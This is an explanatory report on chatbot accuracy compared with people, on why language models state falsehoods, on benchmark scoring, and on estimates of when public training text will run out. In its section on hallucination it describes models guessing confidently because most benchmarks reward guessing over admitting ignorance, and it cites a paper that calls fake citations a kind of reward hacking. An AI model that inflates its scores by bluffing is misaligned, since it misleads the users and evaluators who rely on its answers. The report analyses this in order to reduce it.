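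A model's help can improve people's accuracy even on questions where the model has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the model got wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could easily be chance. The overall gain, weighted by the number of questions, was about 10 points.

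### Do people notice less when errors are rare?

People have less reason to check a model that is seldom wrong. If checking an answer takes three minutes and 5% of answers are wrong, a careful reader finds one error an hour on average. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes five hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that employers would therefore have to pay people much more to stay vigilant as AI improves.

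An experiment with recruiters supports part of this. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters software that recommended job candidates. According to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs, either with software that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate or with none. Recruiters with less accurate software were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically.

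The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, while the tool's success rates would have justified bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents. People trusted the better tool more, but by less than its record warranted. They had to write their own prompts, which may explain some of their caution. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool and did not test whether people spotted its mistakes.

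In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, several participants checked more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. If failures prompt checking, people will probably check less when failures are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in data labeling, where people miss more of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare.

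None of these experiments varied a chatbot's error rate and counted the false statements that readers missed. Even if people catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, the better model will usually leave them with fewer errors. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and users stop checking altogether, they are left with errors in 2% of answers. That is worse than before only if they used to catch more than 80% of the errors. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments caught only about 20% of wrong answers.

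The danger is greater when people respond to a better model by using it for riskier decisions. Mistakes in 2% of answers about medicines can do more harm than mistakes in 10% of answers about films.

Showing people how uncertain a model is might help them check the answers that are wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no indication of the model's uncertainty checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. Participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer searched the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, so they still left about half of the wrong answers unsearched. General warnings are less dependable. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which a warning made students check ChatGPT's summaries of academic sources more often but had no significant effect on whether they checked its mathematics.

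### Choosing the right comparison

For everyday questions, users need to know whether they will make fewer mistakes with a chatbot than with what they would otherwise use, usually a search engine. Policymakers need the same comparison to decide whether to recommend chatbots to the public. Testing the model alone against people is more relevant when the model will act without anyone reading its answer first, for example by sorting applications automatically.

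The medical and political trials rightly compared people using 2024 chatbots with people using search, and they give no good reason to think that the chatbot users made fewer errors. Current models are much more accurate and can search the web, so they probably help more, but we don't know how much more. A new trial should also include a group that sees the model's answer to a complete, expertly written question. If that group did much better than people who wrote their own questions, developers could help users more by getting models to ask for missing details than by raising test scores.

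The choice of control group also matters, because search engines now put AI summaries above their links. If that group searches as usual, the trial would compare two ways of using AI. That comparison is realistic for someone choosing between a model and a search engine today, but a policymaker who wants to know what AI has changed would need a third group whose search results contain no summaries.

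Such a trial should also last longer than one session. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study in which 67 people judged whether news items were genuine over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points. The study used a small sample and only about 50 news items, so the size of the decline is uncertain. If the decline is confirmed, a chatbot could reduce people's errors while they use it but leave them making more errors without it.

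## Why do models still state falsehoods, and how do their errors differ from ours?

Developers train frontier models on more text than any person could read, yet the models still invent dates, references and quotations. The best-known explanation is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that later training fails to remove these errors because most tests reward guessing.

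### How true text leads to false statements

The argument begins by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard, because anyone can use a model that writes as a judge, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If that judge is often wrong, the model must also write falsehoods. The exact relationship is

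err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the judge's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and the threshold is 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. A model with a small gap is calibrated in this limited sense, and pretraining tends to keep the gap small.

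If the training text never mentions a person, the model can do no better than give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the judge rejects them all, including the right one. Half the statements it judges are true, so its error rate is 50%. The formula then gives a minimum error rate for the model of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

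Models make few errors in spelling and grammar because these follow patterns. A model can use the patterns to recognise a well-formed sentence that was not in its training data.

A model could avoid the birthday error by writing "I don't know". But pretraining teaches it to imitate its training text, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date. A calibrated model will write "I don't know" about as often as such statements appear in that text, which is much less often than it should.

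Kalai and colleagues then estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model may well memorise a fact that appears once, but the number of such facts indicates how many others are missing altogether.

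The floor is approximate. Among other corrections, the proof subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This lowers a 20% floor by almost 12 points with a million examples, but by only half a point with a billion. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirmed the link between one-off facts and errors.

### Why guessing pays

Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to say that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with even a tiny chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that response lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

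They also reran SimpleQA on OpenAI's smaller models. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When they told it to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its score improved by the usual measure, the share of questions answered correctly, even though it answered another 62% of the questions and got fewer than one in ten of those right.

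Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, it can expect to score

*c* − (1 − *c*) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2 points. (The preprint from OpenAI gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which contradicts its own formula.)

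Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would be serious. They call this an open rubric.

To see how scoring affects developers' choices, they tried a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results when the question didn't mention a penalty. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores.

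| | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested.

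The models kept guessing even when told the penalty for a wrong answer. When that penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

### How far the explanation goes

The floor applies to a base model that is asked questions in roughly the same proportions as they occur in its training text. People should see fewer errors than the floor implies if they mostly ask about famous events, and more if they ask about obscure ones. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains some, and models copy some of those.

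A finished chatbot can in principle do better than the floor. OpenAI's preprint points out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes to Xu and colleagues the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But that result is about whether a model can answer every question correctly, and a model that abstains has not stated a falsehood.

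Models have often made up references, which is harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text, and the minimum rate of errors about them should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, models also get wrong some facts that the training text repeats, and the share of facts that appear only once underestimates how often they err.

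Other researchers object to the theory's definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything that belongs to the kind of text the model learned from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The later papers avoid this by letting the researcher decide which statements count as errors.

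A model only computes the next token, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more likely. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63% to under 2% when researchers told it to guess. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because tests reward guessing, on the grounds that a model that only computes the next token never chooses between answering and holding back. That doesn't follow, because training can change how often a model holds back.

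*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a fairer criticism, that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a lack of knowledge and an incentive to answer, without measuring how much each contributes. The benchmarks may also not be the only incentive. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that incentive.

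### Knowing more or guessing less

One prominent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them to make them hard for current models. The models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

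Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, and answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't have the answer, so it can be high even if most of the model's answers are correct.

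Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it answers 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right, is therefore 69% (22 ÷ 32). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%.

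Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it is at most Fable's 46, and its accuracy is at most about 48%.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 48% | 2–4% | At least 50% | 4% |

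Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. Carbon beats Fable if the harm is more than about half the good. Argon beats Carbon only if the harm is at least four times the good, or more than that if Argon's accuracy is well below 48%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, Fable is right about 76% of the time when it answers, and Carbon about 93%.

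A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier table from Artificial Analysis. At the benchmark's launch, a program that answered no questions would have come fourth out of 36 on net score. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more accurate but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

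No one has published a human score on this test, but the survey of Americans' financial knowledge allows the same calculation. When adults didn't answer one of its eight questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer about 43% of the time (23 ÷ 54), a rate between Fable's and Carbon's. The comparison is rough because the survey was multiple-choice and offered "don't know" as an option on every question, but it doesn't support the idea that people reliably know when not to answer.

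### Failing at easy things

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models got more questions right but still failed some that people found easy. People expect someone who can solve a hard problem to manage an easy one, but that expectation was a poor guide to the models of the time. The larger models also gave wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided answering.

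Later tests suggest one reason. OpenAI's 2025 preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI's chatbot did no better. Models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

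Such failures have become rarer, and the best models are now roughly level with people on SimpleBench's trick questions.

People slip at simple tasks too, and many would say that a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers. But people can correct most of their slips by looking again, whereas DeepSeek-V3 got the letter count wrong ten times in a row. An error is also a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than to a person's. If an accountant can't add, a client has good reason to doubt the rest of her work, but a model that can't count letters may still be excellent at tax law. Similarly, a model that answers a few easy questions correctly may still fail the next one.

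### Different answers to the same question

Models can also contradict themselves. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation, in which a model gives arbitrary or incompatible answers when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

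This can also happen on public questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff examined the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the most sensitive topics. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

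Errors that stayed the same may be more worrying, because someone who repeated the question to check an answer could easily get the same mistake. For example, Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and describing rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

A person who has to guess a date may also guess differently next week, but most people remember what they said and feel some pressure to explain a change of mind. Chatbot users can partly make up for the lack of this check by asking the question again in a new conversation and comparing the answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that works in much the same way. It caught most of the wrong answers from three of the models but missed two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Agreement between two answers is therefore useful evidence, though much weaker than a good source.

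### Fluent confidence

A false answer from a model usually reads like a true one. When asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion. Claude's was a closed-end investment fund, and its answer included the stock exchange where the fund supposedly trades.

People make confident errors too. Kalai and colleagues point out that students bluff in written exams. But people also hesitate, say "I think", or offer "sometime in autumn" when they can't remember the date. Listeners can use these signs, even though some speakers are misleadingly sure of themselves. A model that writes "30 September" in the same tone whether or not it has any basis for the date deprives readers of a signal they are used to.

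Models often contain information about how uncertain their answers are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. This suggests that later training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy, though GPT-4 is an old model and multiple-choice questions are an easy case.

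### One mistake for millions of readers

An error in a widely used product can reach far more people than one person's mistake. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology argues that this scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate.

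A model that is wrong less often than people can still mislead more of them at once. Imagine that 1,000 people have the same question. If each asks a different friend, and the friends are independently wrong 5% of the time, about 50 people will be misled. If all 1,000 ask a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on 2% of questions, the average falls to 20, but each question misleads either everyone or nobody. Comparing answers can reveal a friend's mistake but not the chatbot's, because everyone who asked the chatbot got the same answer.

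Bader's worry applies mainly to errors that every user gets, such as an outdated rule or a misconception copied from the training text. When a model is guessing, different users may get different wrong answers. Newspapers and textbooks have always spread the same mistake to many readers, and newspapers correct few of their mistakes. A developer can fix an answer for everyone who asks later, though people who have already read the wrong answer are unlikely to hear about the correction.

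### Which errors would more data remove?

More training text can help with rare facts, but only if it repeats them. If a text gives the birthdays of 10,000 people once each, adding another independent mention of each birthday would leave no fact that appears only once. Adding the birthdays of 10,000 different people would give the model a chance to learn more birthdays, but every fact would still appear only once, so its minimum error rate would stay the same. Larger models may also help, since they memorize more of their training text.

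Search can supply recent facts, such as a rule that changed last week, which no model can learn in pretraining. Google DeepMind (2025) tested recall and search separately, and Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall and 55% fewer on search. Search can also find many rare facts, such as those in an obituary that appeared only once, which a model may not learn reliably from training. A shortage of training text therefore matters less for facts that remain on the open web. If the search fails, however, the model must still either guess or abstain.

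Reducing guessing requires different training. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only 5% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong, with an accuracy of 59%, because it abstains on most of the questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68%, but if it kept guessing as often as it does now on questions it can't answer, its accuracy would have to rise to about 93% to match Carbon's error rate. No plausible amount of extra text would achieve that soon on questions chosen for their difficulty. On hard questions answered from memory, most of Fable's errors therefore come from answering when it should have abstained. The proportion may be quite different on everyday questions, where models can answer more from memory and can also search.

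Some questions have no answer in any public text, such as the birthday of someone who has never disclosed it. A model can avoid an error on these only by declining to answer. But a more cautious model also withholds some right answers, as Gemini 3 Pro did when the safeguard cut its accuracy by 10 points. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so the developer has to choose one level of caution for both people checking a drug dose and people settling a bet.

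## How much public text is there, and when will training have used it?

More training text can correct some of a model's errors, but only while developers can find more of it. The best-known estimate of the supply comes from the Epoch AI study *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock is the amount of text good enough to train on, adjusted upward for the benefit of training on it more than once. The study gives an 80% chance that developers will be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

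### From web pages to usable text

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They measured what share of a large sample of web pages contained each of 100 words, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate across the 100 words was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They took the counts from Google's interface for programmers, which gives about twice as many results for the same words as the ordinary search page, so this step alone could be wrong by a factor of two.

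An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens (250 billion pages × 7,000 ÷ 4). A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each value gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of the web is junk or duplicated text. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text that remains after removing duplicates. They relied partly on an experiment in which the best results came from keeping about 10% of a raw web crawl. Adding the rest brought no apparent benefit over repeating the best 10%.

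The last step is to allow for repetition. Earlier experiments suggested that training on a dataset several times could make it worth 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues reduced the upper limit to 5, because larger gains would require many inefficient passes. With middling values for both adjustments, the result is about 400 trillion tokens (510 trillion × 0.2 × 4). Their paper uses 400 trillion to estimate when the text runs out, while their summary gives the stock as "on the order of 300 trillion", a small difference compared with the uncertainty. Dividing 300 trillion by the repetition factor of 3 to 5 gives 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

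### Why the forecast moved by four years

Epoch AI's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), was much gloomier. It projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It estimated the high-quality supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that developers needed a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

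Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections did. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold. Researchers also found that models can usefully train on the same text several times, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together these changes raised it from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, and moved the most likely date for training to have used it all from 2024 to 2028.

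So the estimate grew because researchers learned to use text they had previously ruled out, and it could grow again for the same reason. The early forecast was also too low, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. But datasets have been growing so fast that even a large error in the estimated stock changes the date when training will have used it all by only a few years.

### When would training use all of it?

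A common approximation for the compute needed in pretraining is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal settings) and *D* is the number of tokens it reads. Each token costs about six operations per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that a given amount of compute produces the best model when *D* is about 20 times *N*. Substituting *N* = *D*/20 gives *C* = 0.3*D*², so 300 trillion tokens correspond to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP and a model with 15 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28, because they use 400 trillion tokens.

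Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025, and that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training compute would reach 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times the Grok 4 figure, in about 2.5 years, around the start of 2028.

Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. The resulting model is smaller than the ideal one, but it costs less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, training on 300 trillion tokens takes only 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the wait falls to about 1.5 years, until around the start of 2027. The table shows how the wait changes with the assumptions, including a slower growth rate.

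| Effective stock | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed (FLOP) | Wait from mid-2025 at 5x a year | Wait at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10^27 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 300 trillion | 100 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 300 trillion | 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10^29 | 4.0 years | 7.0 years |

The slower rate is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI says that within a few years their growth could depend much more directly on how many chips manufacturers produce.

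Grok 4's training run was also still the largest known more than a year after the model's release. If growth had stayed at fivefold a year, the largest run by October 2026 would be about seven times as large as Grok 4's. A developer may have completed a run that size without announcing it, or growth may have slowed. The estimate for Grok 4 is also uncertain, because Epoch AI based it largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch describes as often vague.

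New writing postpones the date very little. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to grow by 0% to 10% a year. At 10%, it would be about 27% larger after two and a half years, which would delay exhaustion by about four months. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers start from, is growing faster, but much of that growth consists of new copies of old pages. It holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). When it had about 250 billion pages, only 75 billion of the addresses were unique.

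#### Reinforcement learning and sparse models

The formula covers pretraining only. Developers now also spend a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automatic check rewards its successes. Reinforcement learning doesn't use up web text, so if it took half of Grok 4's compute, every date in the fivefold column would be about five months later.

OpenAI's recent models also suggest that pretraining has grown more slowly than total compute. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern after GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing.

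Sparse models have the opposite effect. Each token passes through only part of the network, so *N* in the formula counts only the active parameters, and the same compute can process far more text. Qwen3 was trained on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a developer could train a model on 300 trillion tokens with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use the whole stock by 2025 if they trained at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or 2,000 tokens per parameter. No developer is known to have used it all. The date therefore also depends on whether a developer with enough compute can find and filter the text, and expects a worthwhile gain from it.

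### What developers have used so far

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often say how many tokens they used for training. The table gives figures from an Epoch AI list that ends in August 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the list's compute and token figures and the 300 trillion estimate.

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Share of effective stock | Tokens per active parameter |
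|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 5% | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% | 400 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth preview (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 10% | 100 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 5% | 510 |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 8% | 720 |

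Behemoth used more than ten times as much compute as any of the other 2025 models in the table, and its ratio is close to 100 tokens per parameter. That makes 100 a more realistic assumption for a frontier model than 20 or 1,600.

The shares in the table make the supply look more plentiful than it is, because the 300 trillion tokens include an allowance for training on the same text more than once. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens equal about 36% to 60% of the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. But some of the developers' totals probably include machine-written text, and Meta's may include images and video, so the share of human text they have used is uncertain.

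These figures also allow an estimate of the date without relying on compute. Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets for language models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, while the rate in Epoch AI's list is 3.7-fold. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, developers would reach 300 trillion in the autumn of 2027 at the slower rate and around the end of 2026 at the faster one. Both dates assume that datasets kept growing after Qwen3, but Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 came later and used less data.

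The list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be half the effective stock. That figure is probably not a count of text, because the list gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Someone may have derived the larger figure from an estimate of compute, in which case any compute used for reinforcement learning would have been counted as text.

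Developers can also train smaller models on much less text. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on about 11 trillion tokens before the final stages of training, and the Allen Institute for AI used about 6 trillion for Olmo 3, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

Outsiders know much less about the models most people use. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves what to reveal about their training data. OpenAI didn't report the size of GPT-4's dataset, and Google didn't report Gemini Ultra's. Even the amount of compute used to train closed models is often a guess. Epoch AI infers it for several Claude models from their benchmark scores or remarks about what they cost, and labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. To know how close these companies are to using up the supply of public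 text, outsiders would need the number of distinct tokens, the number of passes over them and the share of machine-written text.

#### Had the supply already run out in 2024?

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. The following month, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge for training in 2024.

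The disclosed figures don't support either statement taken literally. The largest dataset on Epoch AI's list by the end of 2024 (excluding those used for some earlier, unrelated kinds of model) was the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, or 6% of the effective stock. By April 2025, Alibaba had doubled that amount. A closed developer may have used more, but to use up even 60 trillion tokens of distinct text, it would have needed over three times as much as Qwen2.5 used.

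Sutskever's statement is more plausible if it refers to text that is easy to get. Common Crawl contains about 130 trillion tokens, according to Villalobos and colleagues. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, it supplies 13 to 52 trillion tokens, and the largest disclosed datasets of 2024 were already within that range. A developer with strict standards could therefore have used nearly everything suitable in Common Crawl. To get more, it would have needed its own web crawler or sources that Common Crawl misses, such as PDFs and pages behind a login (Educating Silicon, 2024).

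He was also right that the web grows far more slowly than developers' demand for text. Musk's version is harder to defend, because much human knowledge is in private records, unscanned books, or people's heads.

### Private text, images and video

Private text could roughly triple the supply before any filtering. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 760 trillion tokens and that messaging apps hold over 1,000 trillion. To get the platform figure, they estimated the amount of text on each of four sites and divided it by that site's share of web traffic. The results ranged from 140 trillion, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook, so the average is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

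The figure for messages is probably too low. It is based on 100 billion messages a day at 4.5 tokens each, but the average message in the sample had 5.66 words. At the paper's rate of 0.8 words per token, that is about 7 tokens, which would raise the estimate by more than half.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all this text would delay running out of training data by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that developers will be able to use it all, because people wrote their messages without expecting a company to train on them, the text is probably of lower quality than web pages, and rival companies control different parts of it. Still, a shortage of public text would put companies under pressure to use private emails and messages, according to *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024).

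The study's estimates are 300 trillion tokens' worth of images and 1,350 trillion of video, with each image or second of video counted as 30 tokens. The figure of 30 is a compromise between an estimate of 3 tokens per image and the hundreds that some image-reading systems use, so both totals could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The video total is also inconsistent with the figures behind it. If people upload 500 hours to YouTube every minute, ten years of uploads at 30 tokens a second contain about 280 trillion tokens. YouTube has 7% of web traffic, so all online video would contain about 4,000 trillion, three times the published estimate. For factual questions, the speech in a video is probably its most useful part. Speech contains at most about 5 tokens a second, which lowers the total to under 700 trillion. Most holiday photographs won't teach a model facts that nobody has written down,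 but recorded lectures and interviews might well do so.

### What kind of text is running short?

People who say AI is running out of data may mean any text, text worth training on, or text on a particular subject or in a particular language. The evidence differs for each.

There is plenty of text if any kind counts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people put between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024, and that the whole web, including the parts search engines can't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion. Qwen3's training data amounts to about 1% of that total.

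Good text may well run short, but how soon depends on what "good" means. Villalobos and colleagues count one dataset as better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. This definition is practical, but it makes the supply depend on current filters and training methods, which is why the estimate grew so much between 2022 and 2024. It also doesn't directly depend on whether the text is true. In the experiment that kept 10% of a web crawl, researchers chose text partly by how well a language model could predict it. Such a filter could keep a fluent biography with the wrong birthday and discard an accurate but oddly formatted table. The supply of text that is both useful for training and reliably true must be smaller than 300 trillion tokens, though nobody seems to have measured it.

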